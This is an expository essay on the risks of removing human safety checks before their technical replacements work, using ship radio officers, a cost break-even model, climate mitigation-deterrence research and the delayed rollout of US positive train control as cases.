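# Removing human safeguards before their technical replacements work

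## Human checks and the technology that replaces them

Railways, airlines, hospitals and software companies employ people whose job includes catching dangerous mistakes, whether made by a colleague or a machine. A second driver watches the signals, an inspector walks the track, and a reviewer reads a change to a program before it goes live. Employers and regulators have removed many of these people because a technical system was meant to take over the task. The system was sometimes already working when the person left, but sometimes it was still on order and nothing replaced them for a while.

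Ships' radio officers were replaced in a fairly orderly way. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, in a part that dates from 1937, required a ship with a radiotelegraph to have radio officers listening continuously for distress calls at sea. A cargo ship could cut the human watch to eight hours a day if it had a working automatic alarm that ran whenever the officer was off duty. In 1988 governments agreed to replace the radiotelegraph with the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS), a set of satellite and radio equipment that sends and receives distress alerts automatically. Congress dropped the radio officer requirement for American ships with the new system in 1996, but under Title 47 the exemption starts for each vessel only when the Coast Guard determines that the equipment is "installed and operating in good working condition".

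Servidio (2004), in *Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS) Operator Requirements*, told Coast Guard inspectors to check the ship's radio certificate, the operators' licences and the maintenance arrangements. Inspectors could also check the log for the tests due before each departure, or ask an operator to make contact over two of the systems. The radio duty passed to the deck officers.

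### Human and technical safeguards

A human safeguard, or human check, is a person whose task includes noticing or stopping a dangerous error. A technical safeguard is a device or program meant to notice or stop the same kind of error. Engineers have several words for both (barrier, defence, protection layer), and Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, found no definition that industries share. His own covers any means, physical or not, planned to prevent, control or mitigate an accident. Because the means must be planned, the definition includes a second driver who also has other work to do, but not a passer-by who happens to shout a warning. Of the arrangements Sklet describes, the closest to a second driver or a reviewer is a second operator who monitors the first, detects the error and either corrects it or points it out.

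A person acting as a safeguard does several things, and a machine can take over some of them without the others. *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (Miché and Périnet, 2009), a method written for the French industrial risk institute INERIS, divides the task into detection, diagnosis and action. For example, an operator sees the pressure in a reactor rising, works out what to do, and closes a valve. In technical safeguards, the corresponding parts are the sensor, logic and actuator. Many safeguards combine human and technical parts, as when a worker on a round notices a gas leak and presses a button, and an automatic system shuts the plant down. The old radio alarm was also mixed, since it took over the listening and left the response to the officer. The method excludes ordinary production work, such as loading a chemical into the reactor. By the same rule, sending the shipowner's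 telegrams was not a safeguard.

People are not very reliable at safety tasks. Miché and Périnet assume that a person fails at one time in a hundred at best, and more often when working conditions are poor. An industrial standard they cite puts the chance that an operator fails to respond to an alarm at one in ten, and the chance that a person under stress fails at one in two or worse. Regulators often require a replacement to provide an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the old one. Because the old arrangement relied on a fallible person, a device can fail now and then and still pass. But these failure rates cover only the tasks that somebody wrote down. Miché and Périnet concede that their model leaves out people's capacity to anticipate hazards, and that no one can list in advance all the situations a worker will meet. A device that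 fails less often than a person at a listed task may still be unable to handle the situations nobody listed.

### What "deployed" can mean

A technical safeguard can be at any of five stages of readiness.

1. Promised: a manufacturer, company or government has said that it will come.
2. Required by rule: a law or a regulator has ordered it, usually by a date.
3. Installed: the equipment or software is in place, whether or not it works yet.
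4. In daily service: it runs in ordinary operation, and the operation relies on it.
5. Shown to be as safe as what it replaces: somebody has compared the new arrangement with the old and found no loss.

Not every device goes through all five stages. Many enter service without any rule, and many never reach the last stage because nobody makes the comparison. "Deployed" can refer to any of the final three stages, so people on different sides of a dispute can use the word honestly and mean different things.

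Positive train control (PTC), the American system that slows or stops a train to prevent certain collisions, overspeed derailments and other operating errors, shows how large the gap can be between installing a system and running it. *Positive Train Control* (Fleming, 2018), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that two-thirds of passenger railroads had installed more than 90 percent of their equipment by the middle of 2018. Only eight of the 28 commuter railroads had begun to run the system in regular service, even as a trial.

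GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) describes several steps between installing the equipment and completing the system. Railroads test the components in the field, separately and together. They then run equipped trains in regular service under set conditions, which GAO calls revenue service demonstration. The Federal Railroad Administration describes the system as "cut-in", meaning switched on. Railroads also have to show that one railroad's locomotives respond to the system on another's track, because a system that protects the owner's trains may not protect a visiting one. Finally, the regulator reviews a safety plan and certifies the system. At the end of 2019, five railroads were running the demonstration on all their required routes but still lacked something needed for completion, such as the certificate. Judged by the third and fourth stages, those systems were deployed, but only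 four of the 42 railroads under the mandate had finished every step.

Certification does not complete the fifth stage. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a widely known scale of technical maturity, reserves its top level for systems proven in successful missions. The scale rates only the machine, so a technology can reach the top level without anyone having asked whether a train with the machine and one person in the cab is as safe as a train with two people and no machine.

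### The interim period

The interim period is the time between the removal of the human check and the day its replacement works in service. It is zero if the person stays until that day, and it has no end if the replacement never comes. Sklet's list of published criteria for a safeguard's quality includes the delay between conceiving the safeguard and implementing it, which starts earlier than the interim period. The employer or regulator can schedule the removal, but it is much harder to schedule the day the replacement will work.

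Plans for the shore side of the maritime system slipped. In an early instruction, the U.S. Coast Guard expected that continuous digital watch over coastal waters, out to about 20 miles, might not be in force until 2001 or later. It declared that coverage in January 2015, based on the demonstrated performance of its stations (U.S. Coast Guard, 2015). In the same instruction, it said it intended to have a medium-range service fully effective when the international system took effect. The Coast Guard says the United States has no such service today, and it closed the radio infrastructure on that band in 2013.

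Ships could still communicate in the meantime. Those that go beyond the range of the coastal stations must carry satellite or long-range radio equipment, so the missing shore coverage removed one of several layers of protection. The FCC, the American communications regulator, also exempted larger fishing vessels and small passenger vessels from carrying the new digital radio until a year after the coastal service began, which at least spared them from buying radios that no one on shore was monitoring.

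### Six classes of case

Decisions about human checks and their replacements fall into six classes, based on how far along the replacement was on the day of the decision.

1. The human was removed before any replacement worked.
2. The human was removed for a replacement that worked but did less than the person had done.
3. The human was removed while the replacement was installed but not in reliable use, because it was faulty, switched off or unfamiliar to the staff.
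4. The human was removed after somebody had shown equal safety.
5. Somebody proposed removal, and a regulator, court or employer refused or postponed it.
6. No human was removed, but an activity went ahead on the promise of a future safeguard.

A case's class does not depend on its outcome. A company that dismisses its inspectors a year too soon still belongs in class 1 if no accident follows, and a case in class 4 stays there even if a serious accident follows the careful comparison. If an industry withdrew people in steps, each step needs its own classification because the technology may have improved in between. Class 6 has no interim period in the strict sense because no human checkers were removed. The corresponding gap begins when the activity does, for example when an AI model is released and its makers expect better tools for inspecting it later.

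The radio officer is harder to classify than the statute suggests. In a 1995 notice, the U.S. Coast Guard described the new methods as an improved way to send a distress alert, which would suggest class 4. Some seafarers disagreed. A report in the Nautical Institute's *The Demise of the Morse Code*, written before the changeover of February 1999, called the system unreliable and objected that the radio had become an extra duty for a bridge officer who was often alone on watch and would switch off receivers when they grew noisy. A comment printed with the report acknowledged that some readers might hear in it the bitterness of officers whose training the industry no longer wanted. That may be so, but the complaint was about attention, and inspecting the equipment could not have settled it. Class 2 seems to fit better, because the equipment worked and did several things better than Morse, but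 the ship no longer had to carry anyone whose main job was to listen.

Two invented cases put more strain on the scheme.

Suppose a fuel depot requires a second operator to look at the outlet valve before anyone fills a tank. The operators stopped walking to the valve years ago and now sign the sheet at the end of the shift. The manager abolishes the signature and orders a valve sensor, which will arrive in six months. This changes nothing in practice, because nobody was looking at the valve, although under the written rule the case is class 1. Miché and Périnet insist that an assessor compare the prescribed task with the work people actually do, and Sklet notes that accident investigators have a separate heading for barriers that were in place but not used. On that view, the check disappeared when the operators stopped walking to the valve. Unless they stopped because a sensor was expected,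 the case is one of neglect and belongs in none of the six classes.

But if the depot may compare its sensor with a check that has become only a signature, almost any sensor will pass as equally safe, and the depot benefits from its own neglect. Actual practice should therefore determine the date of removal, but the test of equal safety should compare the sensor with the check as a competent depot would have carried it out. Abolishing the rule also has a drawback, because an auditor can revive a dormant check only while the rule still exists.

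Suppose a tram company takes the attendant off each tram and puts one attendant in a control room, with screens for ten trams and a button that can stop any of them. A human still supervises every tram, but whether the check survives depends on the hazard. When a child steps onto the track, somebody has perhaps two seconds to brake. An attendant on board is already looking ahead, but the one in the control room has to be watching the right screen, understand what is happening and press the button, and the command then has to reach the tram. The human check for that hazard is gone, so how the move is classed depends on how well the tram's own obstacle detection works on the day of the move. A door that jams at a stop allows a minute or more, so the check for that hazard has only moved to the control room.

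Miché and Périnet set minimum conditions for giving a human safeguard any credit, including response time and independence. The tram company may also fail the independence condition. If one data link carries both the tram's instructions and the video, a single fault disables the tram's guidance and cuts off the video to the person watching it. The same staffing decision can therefore be class 1 for one hazard and no removal for another. If the decision must have a single label, it should be the one that applies to the most serious hazard that lost its check.

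### Why nobody can give a frequency

No one keeps a register of decisions to remove human checks. A company that cuts a job seldom has reason to record that the job was a safeguard, let alone how far along its replacement was. Cases become known mainly when, after an accident, investigators ask who used to be there, or when a union, professional body or regulator objects.

Accident reports and disputes both give a distorted picture of how often companies remove checks too early. Suppose 200 companies withdraw the same check, half of them before the replacement works and half after. Ten of the early group and two of the late group then have accidents that reach the newspapers. Someone who works from accident reports finds twelve cases, ten of them early, and concludes that five in six removals come too early, when the true share is half. Disputes distort the picture differently, because a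 regulator's refusal leaves a public document, while an early removal that nobody contests and that harms nobody may leave no record.

Records are thinner still for AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, American law requires aviation operators to report accidents and incidents, but the database's compilers had no compulsory AI reports to draw on. They collected incidents that the popular or research press had covered, and they ask readers to treat the result as a record of "public incidents". A later analysis by the AI Incident Database adds that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from this record. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) also found that sampling bias heavily affected the database's statistics, but its method still yielded lessons from individual cases by comparing similar incidents that did and did not draw a response.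 Researchers studying withdrawn checks could make the same kind of comparison. Known cases can establish that early removal happens and how, and they set a minimum for how often.

Better accident reporting would not close the gap, because calculating a frequency also requires counting the removals after which nothing went wrong. Aviation has had a similar problem. The NASA Office of Inspector General described the voluntary system through which American aviation staff report safety problems as unsuitable for statistical comparison of safety over time. To complement it, NASA's project managers designed a survey that would question pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers whether or not they had anything to report. Researchers could similarly ask a sample of operators which human checks they have withdrawn, and what replacement technology was working on the day each person left.

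## The argument for removing a human check early

An employer who withdraws a check before its replacement works is not necessarily careless. The interim period may be short, the person may have caught very little, and the money that would have kept them on might have bought more safety elsewhere. At its strongest, the case for early removal rests on five premises:

1. The technology will arrive on time.
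2. It will do what the human did.
3. It will be working whenever anyone relies on it.
4. The human adds little safety in the meantime.
5. Waiting has a cost that early removal avoids.

All five premises can be true at once. For example, two operators in a control room might watch the same panel. The supplier's automatic replacement for the second operator already runs at three similar plants, and in four years the second operator has never raised an alarm that the first hadn't already raised. Keeping the second operator until the installation date means paying a salary for almost no protection. Anyone who objects to this argument has to say which premise is false, and by how much.

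### The break-even sum

Let L be the number of dangerous events a year, h the share that only the human catches, and C the average harm from each event that gets through. Removing the human then causes expected harm of LhC a year. Let S be the yearly saving, mostly wages. Over an interim period of D years, early removal has a net cost of

D × (LhC − S).

The alternative is to keep the human until the replacement works. The comparison covers only the time before that day, because the employer saves the wages from then on either way.

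If S exceeds LhC, removing the check is worthwhile whether or not anyone has promised a device. If LhC exceeds S, removal makes a loss in every year of the interim period, and shortening the period only reduces the total loss. A firm promise that the device will arrive in eighteen months is then a reason to wait for it. Early removal can still be worthwhile if waiting would forfeit some one-off gain, K, but only if D is less than K / (LhC − S). An employer who cites the coming technology as the reason to remove the check now therefore has to say what K is.

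Suppose a railway has ten dangerous events a year (L = 10). The second person in the cab catches three in ten that would otherwise be missed (h = 0.3), and each missed event does $4 million of harm on average (C). Removing that person causes $12 million of expected harm a year and saves $9 million (S), a net loss of $3 million a year. Acting now also secures a one-off gain of $12 million (K), so the plan breaks even if the replacement device takes four years. If the device takes three years, the railway loses $9 million and gains $12 million, leaving it $3 million ahead. If the plan slips in the same proportion as positive train control, which took American railroads about 12 years instead of 7, three years become slightly more than five and the loss grows to about $15.4 million, which exceeds the one-off gain.

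Because the loss grows linearly with D, the average delay matters more than the most likely one. Suppose the railway's managers are 90 percent sure of the three-year date and see a 10 percent chance that the device never works and the seat stays empty for twenty years. The average delay is then 4.7 years, which is past break-even, so the plan is a net loss on average even though the schedule will probably hold.

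The device's coverage and reliability also matter. If it covers only some of the hazards the person watched for, the interim period without protection never ends for the others. If it is out of service one day in twenty with no person as backup, a twentieth of the $12 million, or $600,000 a year, comes back.

Under British safety law, an employer may reject a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, rather than just larger, according to HSE, the workplace safety regulator. HSE has no fixed formula for "grossly", but one of its rules of thumb lets costs reach three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. If the second person in the cab counts as the measure, the invented railway would need to save more than $24 million a year at the lowest factor before it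 could remove that person. HSE adds that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument, and that nobody may use one to undermine existing good practice.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note to inspectors that the regulator has since withdrawn, was blunter: "Relaxation of control measures will be exceptional". Its examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. In both cases, the risk is already known to be lower when the employer relaxes the control, whereas it is not yet known to be lower when a replacement device is still on order.

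### What waiting can forfeit

K is easy to overstate, because most of the advantages of removal recur every year and belong in S. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, argues that conductors based on the ground can drive straight to a train that needs them, respond faster and have a better quality of life. Railroads could get the same benefits after a replacement for the conductor in the cab was working, so they are not a reason to remove the conductor early.

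A bargaining window is a better candidate. A labour contract may come up for negotiation only once in several years, and the employer may doubt that the union will offer the same concession next time. American railroads treat crew size as something to bargain over. When the federal government required two-person crews in 2024, the head of their association complained that the regulator was "upending the collective bargaining process", according to Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*. But the two sides can sign now and agree that the removal takes effect when the device works. The employer then keeps the concession, and there is no gap between the human check and its replacement.

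The savings may also pay for the technology. A company that cannot borrow may have to choose between removing the check early and having no device at all, and K then includes every accident the device would prevent over its life. This is probably the best argument for early removal. A company that can borrow loses only the interest by waiting, and it must not count the same wages in both S and K.

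Retirements can force an employer to decide whether to remove the check early. If half the inspectors leave this year, the employer has to recruit and train successors for a job that will end in three years. K is the cost of doing that or the cost of the cheapest stopgap, whichever is lower. The stopgap might be a bonus for staff who stay on or a contract with an outside firm.

Competition produces a K that is real for the company that keeps its check but mostly illusory for everyone else. A rival that drops its check can cut its prices and take customers who never come back. The rival gains the business the company loses, and if every firm drops its check, they all run the risk without winning customers from each other. A rule that holds all firms to the same date would remove this kind of K.

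### Outside the formula

The value of h is hard to estimate because it depends on what would have happened if the person had not been there, and a driver whose colleague calls out a red signal in time has little reason to file a report. In the invented example, an h of 0.2 makes removal profitable at once with no device, while an h of 0.4 brings break-even forward from four years to under 21 months. L may be even harder to estimate. HSE warned in a note, since withdrawn, that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The regulator wants employers to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially when they use the calculation to show that a measure is unnecessary. Some employers have not had to do the calculation. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, railroads could have started one-person operation without a rigorous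 risk assessment if the 2024 rule had not been introduced.

Averages also hide rare catastrophes. Suppose half of the $4 million average comes from the one missed event in a thousand that costs $2 billion. In a three-year interim period the railway misses about nine events, so it has about a 99 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. If it does, it will record harm of about $6 million a year against savings of $9 million. Nearly every company that tried this would conclude that early removal had saved money, although on average it loses money.

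The formula adds up gains and harms without regard to who gets them. If the invented railway pays for only a quarter of the harm, while passengers, insurers and the state bear the rest, its share is $3 million a year and it comes out $6 million ahead. It also has no financial reason to get the device working sooner, since each year of delay is profitable. Under the withdrawn HSE note, inspectors were to weigh any risk that a measure shifts onto other people against the measure's benefits, which dealt with part of this problem.

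Losing skilled staff makes the mistake last longer. If a railway could rehire its second drivers within a month, it could stop the losses soon after the device fell behind schedule. But experienced people find other work, trainers leave, and the people who remain forget how to work as a pair. The longer the device is delayed, the more the employer needs to bring back second drivers and the harder that becomes.

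### Promised technology and present action

The premises concern what would justify early removal. Whether the promise of a replacement leads people to neglect measures that already work is a separate, empirical question. Climate researchers have studied a version of it called mitigation deterrence, in which the prospect of another remedy, usually machines or forests that remove carbon dioxide from the air, reduces or delays cuts in emissions.

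*The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides the history of climate targets into five phases, from the Rio summit of 1992 to the temperature goals of the Paris agreement. The promised technologies changed from nuclear power to carbon capture at power stations and then to carbon removal. Modellers included each one in the pathways they gave to governments, at first to make the target cheaper to meet. As other emissions cuts slipped, the target came to depend on the technology, though little of it had been deployed at scale. McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise made costly, unpopular but tested measures look less urgent, and that this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. In one of their examples, the promise that power stations would be ready for carbon capture helped developers keep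 building new fossil-fuel plants. That is close to class 6, an activity that goes ahead on the promise of a future safeguard. Their evidence is a reading of history, drawn mainly from Britain, and it cannot establish what governments would have done without the promises.

McLaren (2020), in *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*, estimated that planners might count on 50 to 229 billion tonnes of carbon removal in place of emission cuts and never get it. A further 182 to 297 billion tonnes could come from "imagined offsets", where several parties rely on the same removal. In his example, volunteers plant trees to absorb 100 tonnes of carbon, and the volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a buyer of carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. With side effects included, he put the possible extra warming at up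 to 1.4°C, a plausible worst case that leaves out any helpful effects of the promise of removal. Something similar could happen with human checks if three departments each dropped a different check and all cited the same device, which could replace only one of the checks.

The closest climate counterpart to the break-even sum is a modelling exercise that its researchers describe in Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall 'twice as fast' in case negative emissions fail* (2021). If large-scale carbon removal was certain to work, the model's plan for keeping warming well below 2°C cut emissions by 30 percent over the 2020s. With a 10 percent chance that removal would fail, the plan cut them by 70 percent, the same as with no removal at all. In another run, policymakers kept expecting removal within a decade and it never came, which added about 0.3°C of warming. The exercise shows how a careful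 planner would respond to an unreliable promise, but it isn't evidence of how real planners behave.

Experiments on the public have mostly failed to find the effect. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, ran Facebook advertisements for a large American environmental group and collected about 340,000 observations. Some advertisements presented carbon removal or solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and others mentioned only cutting emissions. People were about equally likely to "like" the group's page or sign up for its newsletter whichever kind they saw, except when the messages were extreme. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, found that information about solar geoengineering had no meaningfully large effect on the choices participants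 made with money they had earned in the study.

Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, reviewed the dispute and found that much of it comes from differences in method. Deterrence is common in modelled pathways, but findings about the real world differ between researchers who study individuals and those who study industries and political interests. They favour the broader approach of studying industries and political interests, and Markusson, Buck and colleagues, in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, later introduced a set of case studies that follow it. One describes how Danish climate policy came to rely heavily on biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil, which let intensive livestock farming carry on much as before, even if nobody intended the delay. The cases are all European, and several show a risk of delay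 more than a measured delay.

Studies of companies are more relevant to an employer's decision than studies of Facebook clicks. Stolz and Probst (2025) compared 89 multinational oil, car and airline companies in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*. Those that bought carbon credits, which let a company claim emission cuts made elsewhere, had reduced their own emissions no faster or slower than the others. Most spent too little on credits for it to matter, but at the airlines that bought the most, credits competed with in-house cuts for money.

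Kim, Li and Wu (2026), in *Carbon Offsets*, found clearer evidence of substitution by studying a ratings agency's change of method, which downgraded some firms through no action of their own. Where in-house cuts were expensive, the average downgraded firm bought additional credits equal to 41 to 57 percent of its direct emissions, compared with firms that were not downgraded. Firms whose boards did not oversee climate matters also bought more credits, with no improvement in quality. Heavy emitters under close scrutiny did not buy more and were more likely to cut their own emissions, which may explain why Stolz and Probst saw so little substitution in their sample. The study shows that firms will choose a cheap substitute over a costly measure when few people are checking, but because the credits were already on sale, it does not show whether the promise of a substitute alone would have the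 same effect.

The climate research applies only partly to human checks. It makes the mechanism plausible, especially where the party that saves money now does not bear the later harm, but it doesn't show how often promises displace checks. Most of it concerns measures that governments and companies never took, so researchers have to guess what would have happened otherwise. By contrast, an investigator can look up when a second driver was removed and what state the replacement was in at the time. An employer can also put a person back, at least for a while, whereas carbon dioxide already in the air stays there unless the promised removal works.

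Climate researchers' proposed remedy may apply to human safeguards better than their estimates do. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, suggest separate mandates for cutting emissions and for removing carbon. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026) also calls for separate targets, so that progress on removal cannot obscure the need for cuts. A railway would do the equivalent by budgeting for the second driver as if the device might never come, and funding the device separately.

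## Positive train control and its missed deadlines

The case for removing a human check early depends on the technology arriving on time. Positive train control (PTC) is a good test of this because Congress set a deadline in law and government auditors followed the work for about ten years. Railroads had until the end of 2015 and finished in the last week of 2020.

### How PTC stops a train

By law, PTC must prevent collisions, overspeed derailments, entry into work zones without permission, and movement through switches left in the wrong position. Railroads may use any equipment that does all this. The large freight railroads chose a system that locates trains by satellite. For its line between Boston and Washington, Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, chose one that reads transponders in the track.

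The computer on the locomotive first determines where the train is. It then looks up that position in a track database, which holds the speed limits and other fixed features of the line, more than 200 kinds according to GAO. The computer receives changing information by radio. Trackside units report the state of signals and switches, and a server in the railroad's office sends temporary speed limits and the train's movement authority, which is its permission to run as far as a given point.

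The computer then works out how much distance the train needs to slow down. With steady braking, a train that is moving at speed v₀ and must come down to v₁ needs a distance of

v₀t + (v₀² − v₁²) / 2b,

where t is the time the brakes take to act and b is the rate at which they then slow the train. Suppose a passenger train is running at 79 miles an hour towards a bend with a limit of 30. Its brakes take five seconds to act and then remove half a metre per second of speed every second. The train needs about 1,240 metres, or three-quarters of a mile. Repeating the sum for each point on the approach gives a braking curve, the highest speed at each point from which the train can still slow down in time. As the train nears that limit, the system warns the engineer, as Americans call the driver. If the engineer does not slow the train enough, the system applies the brakes.

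Real software needs a longer formula. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a 2018 briefing for Congress, lists the train's weight and its distribution, the slope, brake wear and wheel-rail friction as factors in braking, and notes that a large freight train may need several miles to stop. If the rails are slippery and b is really 0.25, the passenger train in the example needs about 2,300 metres to stop, and a computer that assumes 0.5 will brake too late. If the railroad assumes 0.25 every day, the system will slow trains that were in no danger. One commuter railroad told GAO in 2020 that during its tests PTC had been braking trains that were not speeding.

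### Accidents PTC cannot prevent

Most people who die on American railways are trespassers or road users at level crossings, and positive train control (PTC) does not protect either group. The Congressional Research Service counted 7,695 deaths in the ten years to February 2016, of which these two groups made up 95 percent and passengers 1 percent. Railroads have about 2,000 collisions and derailments a year, mostly minor and in yards, and PTC should prevent fewer than 2 percent of them.

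Positive train control (PTC) was also due to cover less than half of the network, about 58,000 of 134,000 route miles, according to *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (Sumwalt, 2018). Robert Sumwalt then chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. Passenger terminals can be exempt if trains keep to 20 miles an hour. In September 2016 a commuter train ran past the end of its track in Hoboken, New Jersey, killing one person and injuring more than 100. The NTSB noted afterwards that PTC is poorly suited to terminals, where stopping distances are very short and trains in tunnels lose the satellite signal.

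### The timetable

The NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents it investigated that PTC could have prevented, beginning with a collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Its first recommendation, in 1970, asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to study whether some form of automatic train control was feasible where passenger trains meet other trains. In 1997, after a collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, had killed eleven people, the NTSB asked the FRA to require such a system wherever passenger trains run. The FRA replied that the technology was expensive and that a heavy burden on passenger railroads could push travellers towards less safe transport. In 2004 it told Congress that the costs still exceeded the direct safety benefits.

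On September 12, 2008, a commuter train engineer who was sending text messages missed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The law requiring positive train control (PTC) took effect 34 days later. In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration still expected PTC to cost far more than it would save. It estimated that PTC would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and would prevent about $90 million of accident losses a year. Some of the components already existed, but nobody had designed or tested them to work together as PTC.

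As early as February 2013, an FRA official could name only four railroads that might be on schedule. In September 2015, less than four months before the deadline, GAO reported on interviews with 29 railroads. Twenty expected to be one to five years late, three had no completion date, and one had an exemption. The other five expected to have PTC running on their own track in time, and four of them were not using the large freight railroads' system, whose central server was still unfinished.

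In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two further years for railroads that met six conditions. A railroad had to install all its hardware, obtain its radio spectrum, train its staff, submit a new schedule and certify that it would comply by the new date. It also had to begin running PTC in regular service on at least some track, but the FRA could accept less from commuter and small railroads. According to GAO, FRA officials said starting field tests might be enough. Many railroads therefore had until the end of 2018 to install the equipment and could put it into daily service later.

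According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementation of Positive Train Control* (2025), the printed record of an October 2018 hearing, PTC was in operation in mid-2018 on 66 percent of the required freight route miles and 24 percent of the required passenger route miles. Four railroads had finished every step by the end of 2018, and GAO reported that no others finished in 2019. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on December 29, 2020, two days before the final deadline, that PTC was in operation on all 57,536 required miles.

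That was the slow end of the range the railroads had given GAO in 2015. By then the companies doing the work had a fair idea of how late they would be, and their forecast was much better than the date in the original law. The 2020 limit may also have helped the slowest railroads finish on time.

### Causes of the delay

In GAO's 2015 interviews, railroads most often cited integrating and field-testing the components as a cause or possible cause of delay. Twenty-two of the 29 railroads cited this work, 21 cited developing the components, and 19 cited interoperability between different railroads' systems.

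Interoperability is hard in the United States because railroads run so many trains over each other's tracks. A railroad that has finished its own work can still have to wait for the railroads it shares track with. One large freight railroad had to decide which of the 260 tenants using its tracks needed PTC. At the end of 2019, the industry had connected about 38 percent of the 218 pairings of host and tenant that required it.

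All the railroads were also buying from the same few companies. GAO heard of two suppliers for the central servers, two for the onboard computers and three for the trackside equipment. One small railroad had trouble getting suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad intervened. The freight railroads had expected a final version of their server in 2014, but it was still being tested in autumn 2015. Laboratory tests of the onboard software found two safety-critical defects within a year, and trials in regular service were suspended as a result. To avoid waiting, some railroads installed hardware before the software was final. One smaller railroad found thousands of defects when it tested its system.

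Radio also caused delays. In 2013 the FCC, the communications regulator, learned that freight railroads had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the required environmental and historic reviews. It asked them to stop building while it worked out a faster procedure, and the railroads told GAO that they lost at least a year. In April 2015 more than half of the commuter railroads still lacked the spectrum they needed.

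Railroads had to fit installation and testing around their train schedules. One single-track commuter line could install equipment only on Sundays and in four-hour windows at night. A GAO director told the Senate Commerce Committee that railroads took two years on average to move from field tests to trials in regular service. Yet GAO had found in March 2018 that 14 commuter railroads planned to start field tests less than a year before the deadline.

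The FRA was slow to see how far behind the railroads were. The railroads' annual reports often left out their difficulties, and the agency did not set up a task force to collect better data until May 2015. The agency had 13 people to give technical support, and it took about seven months to review the first safety plan. Such plans can exceed 5,000 pages. In 2018 it proposed the maximum fine of $27,904 against each of 13 railroads that had missed their own targets for hardware or spectrum. It could have imposed daily fines for missing the final deadline, but a single fine of that size was trivial compared with the $2.4 billion that CSX, one of the large freight railroads, expected to spend on its programme.

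### The railroads' case for more time

Twenty-seven of the 29 railroads GAO interviewed in 2015 wanted an extension, and they had good reason, because a train control system that hasn't been properly tested can be dangerous. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 collision in China that killed 40 passengers, after which it emerged that the control system had not been tested enough. In Spain in 2013, 79 passengers died in an overspeed accident on a train whose control system was switched off because it was not working properly. American railroads could also turn PTC off to keep trains on time while they were still testing it, so a system that braked too often might have been off much of the time.

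Enforcing the 2015 date could also have stopped the trains. John Thune, who chaired the Senate committee, recalled that many railroads had considered halting passenger service and shipments of essential supplies for farming and water purification. Some passengers would have travelled by car instead, which is more dangerous. Some commuter railroads were short of money and also argued on safety grounds that maintenance such as bridge repair should come before PTC.

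The extension probably added little delay. Several railroads told GAO that their schedules would stay the same whether or not Congress extended the deadline.

These are good arguments for allowing more time, but not for going without interim safeguards. The FRA had asked Congress for the power to require other safety technology on particular lines until PTC was ready. It had already imposed interim measures on one railroad in New York. In December 2013 a Metro-North commuter train entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve in the Bronx far too fast and derailed, killing four people. The FRA ordered the railroad to add speed control to its existing signals. Until it finished, the railroad also had to provide another crew member to help control trains at particular places.

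### Deaths before PTC was working

PTC was an added safeguard. The deaths it could have prevented did not result from removing crew members, although the industry has since cited PTC to argue for smaller crews. When the work was complete, the head of the Federal Railroad Administration said that PTC "does not take the place of the men and women" who operate and maintain trains.

Sumwalt counted 22 accidents that PTC could have prevented between the 2008 law and September 2018. They killed 29 people and injured more than 500. At least 15 of the deaths came before the original deadline, during the seven years Congress had allowed.

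The worst of these accidents happened in Philadelphia on May 12, 2015, seven months before that deadline. An Amtrak train entered a curve at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit of 50, and derailed, killing eight passengers and injuring 185. Radio calls about a nearby train hit by projectiles had distracted the engineer. Based on a risk analysis, Amtrak had decided not to install even its older automatic train control on that stretch.

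The next two accidents fell within the extension. On December 18, 2017, an Amtrak train making the first regular passenger run on a rebuilt line near DuPont, Washington, entered a curve at 78 mph, where the limit was 30. It derailed from a bridge onto a highway, killing three passengers. PTC was not yet operating on the line. The NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) called the deaths preventable. The accident fits class 6 because no worker had been removed and passenger service began before PTC was ready. Denver's transit agency, by contrast, had told GAO that its new railway would open with PTC working.

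Work to install PTC contributed to a crash at Cayce, South Carolina, on February 4, 2018. The signals were out of use during an upgrade that included preparation for PTC, so a dispatcher was giving trains permission to move. Somebody had left a switch set for a siding. An Amtrak train ran into the siding at 57 miles an hour and hit a parked freight train, killing the engineer and the conductor. The NTSB said that PTC could have prevented both this crash and the one at DuPont, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal.

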